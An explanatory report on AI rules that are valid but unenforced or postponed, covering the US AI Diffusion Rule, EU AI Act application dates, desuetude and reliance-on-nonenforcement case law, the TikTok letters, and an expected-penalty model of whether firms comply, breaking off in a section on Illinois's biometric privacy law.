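# Dormant and unenforced AI rules and how they shape developer behaviour

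## What makes an AI rule dormant

A dormant rule is legally valid, but no authority enforces it. Several rules on the export of advanced chips, the use of AI in hiring and lending, and the duties of companies that build the most capable models have been dormant for months or years. A rule can be dormant because an agency announces that it will not act on breaches, a legislature postpones the start date, or a country fails to appoint the office that should check compliance. Rules that a government announces or proposes but drops before they become law are unfinished rules rather than dormant ones.

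Both kinds of dormant rule matter to companies, because a data centre or a new model takes a long time to plan and an agency that ignores a rule this year may enforce it the next. A revival is the start or return of enforcement. The steps by which a rule becomes law help explain how it can be valid but idle.

### The stages of a US rule

In the United States, Congress passes statutes that give agencies power to write detailed rules. These rules bind the public "with the force and effect of statutes", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025). Agencies usually make them through notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a proposal, takes comments from anyone, and then publishes a final text.

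The first public sign of a rule is often a nonbinding entry in the Unified Agenda, a list of planned rules that agencies publish each spring and fall. The agency then writes a draft. If the draft is "significant", either for its economic effects or because it raises important policy issues, it goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews drafts for the President before the public sees them. The *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program (EELP) gives 90 days as the general limit for this review, with one possible 30-day extension.

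The agency then publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The comment period usually runs for 30 to 60 days, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), though a complex rule may get 180 days or more. The agency must base its decision on the evidence in the record, not on the number of comments for or against, and it can end the rulemaking if the evidence or criticism is strong enough. If the agency goes ahead, OIRA reviews a significant rule a second time before the agency publishes the final text.

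A final rule always has an effective date, normally at least 30 days after publication, or 60 for significant rules. On that date it becomes law, and its text enters the Code of Federal Regulations, the standing collection of federal rules. It may also have a compliance date, when firms must start following it. The two dates can be months apart, which gives firms time to prepare.

An agency can skip the proposal stage when it finds "good cause", for example in an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* lists other exemptions, including one for military and foreign affairs functions. Agencies that skip the proposal often issue an interim final rule, which is binding once published, and take comments afterwards. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reviewed major interim final rules from January 2013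 to January 2025 and found that agencies had cited good cause for about 71 percent of them.

Interim final rules are important in chip policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule in January 2025. It set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and for the weights (numerical parameters) of the most advanced AI models. BIS used another interim final rule in November 2026 to repeal most of it.

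Enforcing a rule once it is in the Code takes investigators, money and a decision to use them. Removing the rule takes a legal act. The agency can publish a new rule that deletes the old text. Congress can also void a recently issued rule by passing a resolution of disapproval, which the President must sign unless both houses override a veto. If neither happens and the agency stops enforcing the rule, the text stays in the Code.

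### Entry into force and application in the European Union

An EU regulation enters into force soon after publication and is valid law from then on, but its provisions create duties only from the date they apply. Entry into force corresponds roughly to the American effective date, and application to the compliance date.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August. Its general date of application was 2 August 2026, with earlier or later dates for some parts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Act*. The obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models (large models that can serve many purposes, such as those behind chatbots) applied from 2 August 2025, but enforcement of them started on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.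 A provider that ignored those obligations in the intervening year was breaking the law, but the Commission could not yet fine it.

### Dormant rules and unfinished rules

A dormant rule has passed every step needed to become law, and it stays law until somebody repeals it. It may become active as soon as an agency changes its mind or a set date arrives. An unfinished rule has no legal force, so nobody can break it. Firms may still change what they do if they expect it to become law, which is called an anticipatory effect.

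In early 2026, the AI Diffusion Rule for American chip exports was still in the Code of Federal Regulations but was not enforced. On 26 February, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) for review. According to the Unified Agenda, BIS meant to rescind parts of the AI Diffusion Rule and replace them with a "more streamlined framework". *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, reported on 14 March that BIS had withdrawn the draft about two weeks after submitting it. Because OIRA reviews drafts before they are published, exporters could plan around the rule's title and BIS's stated intent, but had no official text.

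The line between a dormant rule and an enforced one is not sharp. Every agency chooses which cases to pursue, and most breaches of most rules go unpunished. A rule enforced by only a handful of investigators is not strictly dormant, but a firm may treat it as dormant if it thinks its chance of being caught is close to zero.

### Routes into dormancy

The most explicit way to make a rule dormant is a non-enforcement policy, an official statement that an agency will not act against breaches of a rule that is still valid. In May 2025, Commerce announced such a policy for the AI Diffusion Rule, telling its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule against anyone. It gave no procedure or timetable for the policy. A year later, GAO examined the announcement in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) and concluded that the rule "remains legally in effect" until Commerce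 finished rescinding it. GAO also noted that Commerce has exclusive responsibility for investigating and enforcing violations of export controls, so no other authority could enforce the rule instead.

A legislature can achieve a similar result by postponing the date a rule starts to apply. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU's AI Act to delay its requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers. They now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 where the AI is part of a product that other EU safety law already covers. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. The requirements have been law since August 2024 but have not yet bound anyone.

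Agencies can also suspend a rule for a fixed time. In November 2025 BIS removed its Affiliates Rule, which extends export restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, from the regulations for one year. The same document restores the text on 10 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Exporters had no duty under the Affiliates Rule in the meantime, so it was not dormant in quite the same sense as the AI Diffusion Rule. They also knew when it would return unless BIS took a further step, whereas Commerce's non-enforcement policy set no date.

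During a grace period, a rule's duties apply but regulators can't yet impose fines for breaching them. Providers of general-purpose models had one from August 2025 to August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that after it ended, the Commission could evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

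A rule can also be dormant because it has no enforcer, or too small a one. EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name the national authorities that supervise much of the AI Act. Denmark had still not named its own a year later, according to *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), in the Danish newspaper B.T. The EU-level office exists but is small. Its unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its powers were about to begin, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. New York City's law on automated hiring tools is another rule with few people checking compliance.

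A pending court challenge can also make a rule dormant. A US court or the agency itself can postpone the rule's effective date while the court hears the case. Without such an order the rule stays valid, but the agency may prefer to wait for the judgment before it spends money on enforcement, and firms may bet that the court will strike the rule down. A judge, rather than the agency, then controls how the dormancy ends.

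The table shows the rules' status in early December 2026. It includes some that are now active, because several of them were dormant until recently.

| Rule | Legal status | Who could enforce it | Does anyone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Diffusion Rule (US) | Valid from 13 January 2025; mostly repealed on 19 November 2026 | BIS | No; BIS never enforced it |
| "AI Action Plan Implementation" (US) | Unfinished; BIS withdrew the draft in March 2026 | Nobody | There is nothing to enforce |
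| Rule on remote access to advanced chips (US) | Interim final rule, valid since 19 November 2026 | BIS | In operation; data centres already serving the customers it targets have 90 days to obtain a licence |
| AI Act: first eight banned practices, such as social scoring (EU) | Apply since February 2025 | Mainly national authorities | Enforcement opened in August 2026; Denmark had no authority in place that month |
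| AI Act: ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual imagery or child abuse material (EU) | Applies since 2 December 2026 | Mainly national authorities | Only just begun |
| AI Act: duties on general-purpose models (EU) | Apply since August 2025 | European Commission | Yes, since August 2026, at an early stage |
| AI Act: high-risk systems (EU) | In force; apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Mainly national authorities | No; the duties have not started |

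The dates for the banned practices come from the European Commission's *AI Act* page. For general-purpose models, "early stage" means that the Commission had begun questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Why the dates matter

Many accounts of the AI Diffusion Rule misstate its status, nearly always because they confuse its dates. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before it appeared in the Federal Register (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Firms had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, and until January 2026 to comply with certain provisions. Commerce announced its non-enforcement policy on 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date.

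By May 15, 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule had been law for four months, and BIS had not rescinded it. Digital Watch's *US scraps Biden AI chip export rule* wrongly describes the rule as withdrawn "just days before it was set to take effect". *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, makes the same mistake and says BIS rescinded a rule that "was to go into effect on May 15".

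The AI Diffusion Rule took effect, and its text stayed in the Code, past its compliance date, for eighteen months after the announcement. An exporter who ignored it in the summer of 2025 therefore had reason to worry. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies had to make "risk-based decisions for compliance". Another firm, Morrison Foerster, described a lack of clarity over whether parts of the rule that restated older BIS guidance were still valid, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally removed most of the text through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), but kept a few provisions, among them a licence exception for chip manufacturing. That document accurately describes the rule as one that "has never been enforced".

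### What dormant rules might change

A dormant or unfinished rule could alter a firm's investment decisions about where to build data centres, whom to sell chips to, and whether to wait before committing money it cannot recover. It could also alter safety practice at AI laboratories, including the tests they run on their models, the safeguards they add and what they publish about both. Finally, it could alter compliance planning, in which firms hire staff, write policies and change products to be ready for a date that may move.

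In all three areas it is hard to tell what the rule caused, because firms have many other reasons to act as they do. Suppose an exporter turned down a data centre customer in Southeast Asia in late 2025. It may have feared a revival of the AI Diffusion Rule, but it may equally have been short of chips, worried about older export controls that BIS was still enforcing, or doubtful that the customer would pay. A laboratory that tests its models for dangerous abilities may be preparing for the AI Act, but its own staff, customers and insurers may want the tests too.

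The usual way to isolate a rule's effect is to compare firms it covers with similar firms it does not, before and after the rule changes. That is difficult here because the rule's licensing requirements were worldwide, so few comparable exporters fell outside it. Commerce also released three new guidance documents with its May 2025 announcement, so a change in exporters' behaviour that month could have come from the guidance or from the decision not to enforce. Commerce told GAO that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace". Testing that prediction would require estimating what exporters would have done had enforcement begun on 15 May.

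## Whether disuse or a promise not to enforce ends a legal duty

In the summer of 2025, exporters deciding whether to follow the AI Diffusion Rule had to know whether they were still legally required to. BIS had never enforced the rule, and Commerce had told its staff not to. Under American law, neither fact normally ends a legal duty. Courts have made exceptions, mostly for people whom officials misled about the law, so a company that relies on non-enforcement risks finding that no exception covers it.

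### Desuetude

Desuetude is the doctrine that a law can lose its force through long disuse. Johnson (2022), in *Dealing with Dead Crimes*, traces it to Roman law, where custom could make law as legislation could, and so could also repeal it. A statute lapsed only if people had disregarded it so widely and for so long that ignoring it had become a custom. A long period without enforcement was not enough on its own, because it could mean that nobody had broken the law or that the emperor had chosen to spare the few who did.

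Later legal systems disagreed about whether a law can lapse through disuse. Nineteenth-century German jurists accepted the idea, as Scottish law did at times, but both required open disobedience as well as disuse. The French, Spanish, Dutch and Italian traditions rejected it. An English court refused in 1712 to apply a statute only seven years old because practice had always been contrary to it, but modern English courts unanimously reject the doctrine.

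A few early American courts were more willing to accept that disuse could end a law. In 1840 Iowa's supreme court declined to apply a thirty-year-old ban on settling public land, because enforcing it would have put many of the state's settlers at risk of prison. State courts had turned against the doctrine by the end of the century, and some surprising prosecutions followed. Philadelphia fireworks sellers, for example, were penalized under a 163-year-old statute that a digest of the state's laws listed as obsolete. In *Desuetude, Due Process, and the Scarlet Letter Revisited*, Chivers (1992) uses the term "American Rule" for the resulting position that disuse gives courts no power to disregard a statute. His explanation is that courts normally strike down legislation only when it violates the Constitution, and they have not seen disuse as a constitutional matter.

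The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *District of Columbia v. Thompson Co.* (1953). Prosecutors had charged a restaurant company under local Acts of 1872 and 1873 with refusing to serve Black customers. Nobody had enforced the Acts for about 75 years, and city officials had licensed restaurants without regard to them throughout that time. One appeals judge thought that disuse had made the Acts unenforceable. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the executive's failure to enforce a law neither modifies nor repeals it, because repealing a law, like enacting one, is the legislature's job. The Court accepted that punishing people under a forgotten law could be harsh, but it treated this as a reason for lenient enforcement rather than a defect in the law.

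Under *Thompson*, disuse still has one modest role. The Court noted that when it is unclear whether a statute gives an agency some power, the agency's long failure to claim that power can count as evidence that it has none. A firm might use this argument against a regulator that suddenly read AI duties into an old, vague statute, but it would not help against an explicit licensing rule.

### The West Virginia exception

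West Virginia is the only American jurisdiction that accepts desuetude as a defence, according to Johnson. The modern test comes from the Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia's *Committee on Legal Ethics v. Printz* (1992). The manager of an oil company had embezzled nearly $400,000, and the owner's son, a lawyer named Charles Printz, negotiated repayment as an alternative to prosecution. A 1923 statute made it a crime to take money in return for not prosecuting. The state bar's ethics committee wanted a public reprimand, but the court dismissed the charges and declared that part of the statute void. Under its test, a penal statute may lapse if it meets three conditions:

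- It forbids only acts that are wrong because the law prohibits them (*malum prohibitum*), and not acts that are wrong in themselves (*malum in se*), such as murder.
- People have violated it openly and pervasively for a long period.
- The authorities have followed a conspicuous policy of not enforcing it.

The court based the test on fair notice, part of the constitutional right to due process. It compared a disused law to a vague one, since in both cases people cannot tell what will get them prosecuted. It added that the legislature can revive a lapsed statute by passing it again.

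The AI Diffusion Rule would have met the first condition, because shipping a chip without a licence is wrong only where the law requires one. Its non-enforcement was also conspicuous, since Commerce had announced it in a press release. But the policy lasted only eighteen months, and the West Virginia court had decades of disuse in mind. The last reported prosecution under the 1923 statute had been in 1938. In *State Ex Rel. Canterbury v. Blake* (2003), the Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia stopped the trial of a pawnshop operator on the same ground. The statute in that case was 22 years old, and the court found only that it had lapsed in one county.

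The rule would also fail the requirement of open violation. Connecticut's drug stores once openly sold contraceptives over the counter despite a state ban, but exporters do not advertise shipments that lacked a required licence. An outsider would therefore struggle to show that violations happened, let alone that they were pervasive. Postponed rules fit this requirement even less well. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems have not started to apply, so nobody could have violated them yet.

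A chip exporter would also find it hard to plead lack of notice. Printz won because a reasonable person in his place would not have expected prosecution. But companies that sell advanced chips abroad employ trade lawyers, and law firms were still warning clients in 2026 that the AI Diffusion Rule was in force.

### Dormant laws in other lawsuits

Disuse can also prevent a law's opponents from challenging it in court. In *Poe v. Ullman* (1961), plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to declare Connecticut's ban on contraceptives unconstitutional. The Court dismissed the case. Four justices reasoned that the state had brought only one known prosecution since 1879, so the plaintiffs faced no real threat of prosecution. Connecticut then prosecuted people under the same law, and the Court struck it down in *Griswold v. Connecticut* in 1965.

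Johnson argues that *Poe* and *Thompson* are consistent, because *Thompson* concerned whether disuse had repealed a statute and *Poe* concerned whether the Court should take up a constitutional question early. The combination is still awkward for a company, which may be unable to get a court to annul a dormant rule because nobody is enforcing it, and cannot plead the dormancy as a defence if somebody later enforces it.

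A disused law can also affect disputes that involve no prosecutor. American courts have relied on unenforced bans on fornication and cohabitation to deny custody to parents, exemptions to taxpayers and insurance cover to policyholders. Other courts have refused to rely on such bans. In 1981, a Massachusetts appeals court held that parents' breaches of these laws were immaterial to custody, because a criminal statute that everyone ignores is in practice the same as no statute. AI companies could face this problem through their contracts. A supplier that promises a lender or customer to obey all applicable law has arguably promised to obey dormant rules too, and the other party can raise a breach even if the agency never enforces those rules.

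### The case for reviving desuetude

Johnson wants American courts to revive the doctrine, chiefly because officials can enforce disused laws selectively. He cites an Idaho prosecutor who in the 1990s charged eight pregnant high school girls and their boyfriends with fornication. Police arrested most of the girls after they applied for public assistance.

The usual objection is that a court violates the separation of powers when it declares a statute void for disuse, because repeal is the legislature's work. Johnson replies that if desuetude were part of due process, a court applying it would be doing what it does whenever it strikes down an unconstitutional law. He also borrows the legal scholar Alexander Bickel's argument that legislators have little reason to repeal a law that troubles almost nobody, so it can survive long after it loses public support. On this view, a prosecutor who revives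 such a law is in effect making law, and a court that refuses to enforce it returns the question to the legislature.

Johnson's proposed test has two steps. The defendant must first show that, for some material period, officials did not meaningfully enforce the law while people openly disregarded it. The government must then prove that it still has a substantial interest in preventing the conduct and that the law directly advances that interest. A few years might satisfy the first step where customs have changed quickly, so this version of desuetude offers the best defence against a young rule, though still not a strong one. Johnson thinks the restaurant in *Thompson* would lose under his test, because the government had a substantial interest in ending racial discrimination. The government would make a similar argument about national security against an exporter, whose best reply might be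 that Commerce itself had called the AI Diffusion Rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The test also covers only crimes, and many export cases end in civil penalties.

### Deliberate non-enforcement

With a young rule, the better argument is usually that the agency chose not to enforce it and said so. Agencies have wide freedom to make that choice. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the unapproved use of the drugs. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review such a refusal. An agency must decide where to spend its staff and money, and judges are poorly equipped to remake that decision. The Court left open whether courts could review a general policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning the agency's duties under the statute.

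A blanket policy covering a whole rule is closer to that possible exception than to the single refusal in *Chaney*. But anyone who wanted BIS to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule would have had trouble testing this in court, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's work under the Act from the usual provisions on judicial review.

*Reliance on Nonenforcement* (2017), by the law professor Price, sets out the constitutional argument against blanket suspension of laws. English monarchs claimed a power to suspend laws, and the US Constitution rejected it by requiring the President to execute the laws faithfully. On this view, officials may overlook past violations but may not excuse future ones. The opposing argument is that federal prohibitions are so broad that no administration could enforce them all, and that publishing the priorities is fairer than leaving people guessing. Price accepts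 that extensive discretion is inevitable but objects when officials use it to permit future violations.

The objection is weaker against Commerce than against a president who suspends a statute. BIS wrote the AI Diffusion Rule and had the power to repeal it, so non-enforcement bypassed the repeal procedure more than it overrode Congress. It may also have made repeal less urgent. Price (2020), in *The Enforcement Mess*, suggests that categorical non-enforcement can undermine efforts to remove unnecessary laws, and an industry has less reason to press for the repeal of a rule that the government does not enforce.

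### When a promise protects a firm

As a general rule, people who accept an official invitation to break the law "must do so at their peril", in Price's words. If reliance on a promise were a full defence, officials could cancel any statute by promising not to enforce it.

The Supreme Court defined the exception in three decisions that overturned convictions. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), a state commission let witnesses believe they had a right to refuse to answer, and the state then prosecuted them for refusing. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), police officials let protesters demonstrate across the street from a courthouse, and the state then convicted them of demonstrating near it. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), a company accused of breaking federal environmental law wanted to show it had relied on the responsible agency's long-standing reading of the statute.

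In each case officials had indicated that the conduct was lawful. By contrast, courts have generally refused to protect people who relied on an official's statement that the government would not prosecute, even where the result was plainly unfair. Marijuana growers and sellers were in this position. From 2009 the Justice Department issued a series of memoranda giving low priority to cases against people who followed their state's marijuana laws, but the memoranda guaranteed nothing and the conduct remained a federal crime.

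Commerce's May 2025 announcement was closer to the marijuana memoranda than to *Raley*. It described the rule's requirements in the past tense, and an exporter might cite that as a hint that they no longer applied. But the wording of a press release is weak evidence of that while the rule is still in the Code.

Price would widen the protection. Lower courts seem to have applied the three decisions only to criminal prosecutions, but he thinks a company should also be able to resist civil penalties if an agency specifically assured it that its plans were lawful. He would also protect people who relied on a promise indirectly, such as those who supplied services to a business that officials had said they would not pursue. He would allow a defence of desuetude after a very long period of open non-enforcement.

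For several years Congress barred the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana laws. Take Care's *When Due Process Reliance Defenses May Bar Enforcement* argues that courts should be more willing to protect reliance on a suspension of this kind than on an agency's promise not to enforce, because Congress could have changed the law itself.

Fan, in *Legalization Conflicts and Reliance Defenses* (2015), goes much further. She argues that reliance is reasonable whenever the officials in charge of enforcement expressly acquiesce, and that the government should not be able to lead people to believe they are safe and then enforce the law against them. Exporters would have had a good defence under her approach. Existing case law is closer to Price's approach, and a careful company would have planned on that basis.

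### How long past conduct stays open

The government has five years to bring a case over a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, according to Pillsbury. It can therefore bring a case until May 2030 over a shipment that breached the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025, the rule's main compliance date, and until November 2031 over one made just before the repeal in November 2026. The next presidential term starts in January 2029, so a new administration would have almost sixteen months to act on even the earliest breaches.

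Repealing a rule does not normally end liability for earlier violations. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), the Supreme Court let prosecutors charge breaches of a wartime price regulation that the government had since revoked.

Other companies can be exposed too. Pillsbury pointed to General Prohibition 10 of the export regulations, which bars people from buying, financing, using or servicing an item if they know that its export broke the rules. A bank or data centre operator could therefore violate it over a shipment that somebody else made. How large the penalties could be and how likely a later administration would be to bring such cases are separate questions.

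### The GAO decision of May 2026

The fullest official analysis of a non-enforcement policy for an AI rule came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether Commerce's announcement of the policy was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. Commerce had not submitted the announcement to Congress or GAO. The Act requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it can take effect, so that Congress can disapprove it.

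GAO divided the announcement into two parts, the planned rescission and the decision not to enforce. It sided with Commerce on the rescission because an unfinished plan gave Congress nothing to review. Commerce said in one version of the press release that it had "announced" a rescission and in another that it had "initiated" one, but it explained that either way it had only begun the process. It had taken none of the steps needed to remove the rule from the Code. GAO had treated another agency's draft guidance the same way in 2024, because that agency was still collecting comments and planned to revise the text.

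Commerce had already decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. GAO compared the statement of that decision with each element of the Congressional Review Act's definition of a rule, which comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies make rules. An agency had issued the statement, and it applied to the future and to everyone the AI Diffusion Rule covered. It also put a policy into effect, since Commerce had changed how it would use its enforcement powers.

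Commerce made three main counter-arguments:

- **The announcement was not final.** Commerce relied on a test from the federal appeals court in Washington, under which an action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. GAO answered that this test governs when a private party can sue, which has no bearing on what Congress may review.
- **It only told the public how Commerce would use its discretion.** GAO found nothing provisional about it. Commerce had given its staff a definite instruction and could point to no comment period, draft or other process still under way.
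- **It was a matter of internal procedure.** The Congressional Review Act exempts procedural rules that do not substantially affect outsiders. Commerce compared its announcement to a 2018 Justice Department memorandum on prosecuting illegal entry, which GAO had placed in that category.

GAO spent longest on the procedural argument. It reasoned that the 2018 memorandum had redirected prosecutors' effort without changing anyone's legal obligations. Similarly, during a twelve-month pause in penalties for student borrowers, payments stayed due and interest kept accruing. Commerce, by contrast, was treating the AI Diffusion Rule as if it no longer existed. Exporters no longer had to seek the licences it required, and they could not use the new licence exceptions it created. GAO thought the closest precedent was a credit union regulator's press statement that ended a duty to report income from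 overdraft fees.

GAO also held that the rule still bound exporters, which makes it hard to see how a press release had changed their obligations. GAO answered that those obligations "no longer function in practice", and that practical effect was enough to bring the announcement before Congress. Whether an exporter had broken the law is a different question, and *Thompson* suggests that a court deciding it would start from the text in the Code.

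The legal consequence was serious, because a rule that an agency has not submitted cannot take effect, but little changed in practice. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, pointed out that GAO cannot force BIS to enforce anything. Had Commerce submitted the policy and Congress voted it down, the President could have vetoed the resolution. Even if the resolution had become law, BIS could have declined, case by case, to enforce.

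The decision mattered more for companies that might need to plead reliance, because after 12 May 2026 they could no longer easily claim to have thought the rule was no longer in effect.

On 31 May, BIS further limited how far exporters could rely on its non-enforcement announcement. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved an older licence requirement, covering advanced chips for companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, to a different section of the regulations. Some exporters asked whether non-enforcement also covered that requirement. BIS replied that it did not, even if the customer was a subsidiary located elsewhere. An exporter that had read the May 2025 announcement as a general amnesty could have been breaking a rule that BIS was still enforcing.

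### The TikTok law as a test of reliance

The law on TikTok shows what large companies want before they will rely on a promise not to enforce a law. In 2024 Congress barred app stores and hosting firms from distributing or supporting TikTok in the United States from 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, had sold the app's US business by then. A company that violated the ban faced a penalty of up to $5,000 for each user who gained access as a result. TikTok had well over 100 million American users, so the total could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than the headline of PhoneArena's *Apple, T-Mobile and Google face billions in civil penalties over TikTok* suggested.

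TikTok went offline in the United States on the night of 18 January. The next day Donald Trump, who had not yet taken office, promised that companies helping to restore it would face no liability. TikTok's service providers relied on that promise and brought it back for existing users within hours. On 20 January Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, until 5 April. The order also covered conduct on 19 January.

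Apple and Google waited longer. They kept TikTok out of their app stores after the order, and even after the Justice Department wrote on 30 January that it would take no action against them. Apple wrote to the department about this on 8 February, and Google emailed two days later. Attorney General Pam Bondi (2025) answered both companies on 11 February in *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*. She repeated the promise and added that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against them for conduct in the period the order covered. TikTok was back in both stores on 13 February. AppleInsider's *DOJ lack of TikTok ban enforcement* attributes the return to the Attorney General's assurance rather than to any change in the law.

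The timing suggests that Apple and Google saw a difference between promising not to sue and giving up the right to sue. A later Attorney General can withdraw a promise. Bondi gave up the claims by relying on her authority over all federal litigation and her power to make settlements that bind future administrations.

The President extended the pause in April, and the Department of Justice (2025) sent new letters the next day. It went further this time, telling each company that it had "committed no violation" and could keep serving TikTok without breaking the law, on the theory that Congress could not have meant the statute to intrude on the President's powers over national security and foreign affairs. That day's letters to Apple and Google again included the sentence giving up claims, but those to Akamai, Amazon, Digital Realty, Fastly, Microsoft and T-Mobile did not.

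It is unclear whether any of this would bind a later administration. The April letters help the companies because they stated that the companies' conduct was lawful, the kind of assurance the Supreme Court protected in *Raley*. They also named each company and came from the only official with power to enforce the law. But the penalties are civil, and courts have rarely let anyone use official assurances to block a civil case. The letters to Apple and Google also record nothing that either company gave in return, which is unusual for a settlement. A court that shared Price's view might conclude that the executive had suspended a statute by letter, and that no wording could give it that power.

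The dispute over TikTok's ownership ended before any court decided this question. The President extended the pause again in June and September 2025, then approved a sale. In January 2026, a joint venture under mostly American ownership took over the US business, with ByteDance keeping just under a fifth of the venture. Unless the letters are legally binding, the general five-year limit on federal civil penalties gives the government until early 2030 to seek penalties for the companies' conduct in early 2025.

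AI chip exporters had much less to show a court. The Commerce Department gave them one press release, addressed to everybody. In it, the department did not say that unlicensed exports were lawful or give up any claims.

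## What ignoring an unenforced rule can cost if it is revived

A company that ignores a dormant rule saves the cost of complying, but it may owe a penalty if enforcement starts before the deadline for bringing a case. The economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968) is the usual starting point for comparing the two. In Becker's model, a person breaks the law when the gain is larger than the expected penalty, which is the sanction multiplied by the chance of incurring it. For a regulated company, most of the gain is the compliance cost it avoids.

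A company deciding whether to follow an unenforced rule has to estimate the chance that the rule will be revived, because authorities can often punish a breach years after it happened. A simple reading of the model misses this risk and favours ignoring the rule, since the chance of a penalty this year is zero.

### A worked example

Suppose that enforcement may begin in any year with chance h, and that the authorities can punish a breach for L years. The rule stays dormant for all L years with chance (1 − h)^L, so it revives in time with chance 1 − (1 − h)^L. After a revival, the authorities find and punish an old breach with chance q. The chance that a given year's breach leads to a penalty is therefore:

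q × [1 − (1 − h)^L]

If a dormant rule has a 10 percent chance of revival each year, it has about a 41 percent chance of being revived within a five-year limitation period. If the agency then has a 50 percent chance of catching an old breach, the overall chance of a penalty is about 20.5 percent. With a $1 million fine, the expected penalty is about $205,000 for each year of breach, so complying at $200,000 a year is cheaper by about $5,000. These numbers are illustrative, and fairly small changes to them would reverse the result.

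| Assumptions | Chance of a penalty | Expected penalty | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base case | 20.5% | $205,000 | Comply |
| Fine of $100,000 | 20.5% | $20,500 | Ignore |
| Three-year limit | 13.6% | $135,500 | Ignore |
| New government in year three, five-year limit | 22.3% | $223,000 | Comply |
| New government in year three, two-year limit | 2.0% | $19,800 | Ignore |

In the last two rows, h varies by year, with an assumed chance of revival of 2 percent in ordinary years and 40 percent in the third year, when a new government takes office. Almost all the risk comes from that one year, so the company's decision depends on whether the limitation period outlasts the current government.

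A fine paid in four years also costs less than the same fine paid today. If the company discounts future payments at 8 percent a year, the expected penalty in the base case falls to about $166,000, and ignoring the rule becomes the cheaper choice. The formula also assumes that a court would reject a defence of reliance on non-enforcement, as it probably would in most cases.

Losses also fall unevenly, which an average doesn't show. A company that has ignored the rule for five years can be punished for all five when enforcement begins, so it could owe $5 million at once after saving $1 million by not complying. A large firm can treat that as an ordinary business risk, but a smaller one might not survive it and may prefer to comply even when the expected penalty is somewhat below the compliance cost. Limited assets can also weaken deterrence. A start-up with $500,000 in the bank cannot pay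 a $5 million fine, so the part it could never pay does little to deter it.

The hardest number to estimate is h, but two laws that went almost unused for years, one in Illinois and one in Europe, give some idea of it.

### Illinois's biometric privacy law

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, after Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint, went bankrupt and legislators worried about what would happen to its customers' data. The Act requires private companies to give written notice and get a written release before they collect fingerprints, voiceprints or face scans. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, or for their actual losses if those are higher. Winners can also recover their legal fees.

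Few people sued for almost seven years. In 2015, people whose faces appeared in uploaded pictures sued Facebook and the photo service Shutterfly over the companies' face-recognition software. Facebook had introduced its software about four years earlier. Workers later sued many employers over time clocks that read fingerprints.

The Illinois Supreme Court made the law much riskier for companies after the suits had begun. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), it held that people could sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. In *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers* (2023), it set the time limit for suing at five years, rather than the one year the employer had argued for. In the worked example, a company that assumed L was one year would have put its expected penalty at $50,000 and underestimated it by a factor of four.

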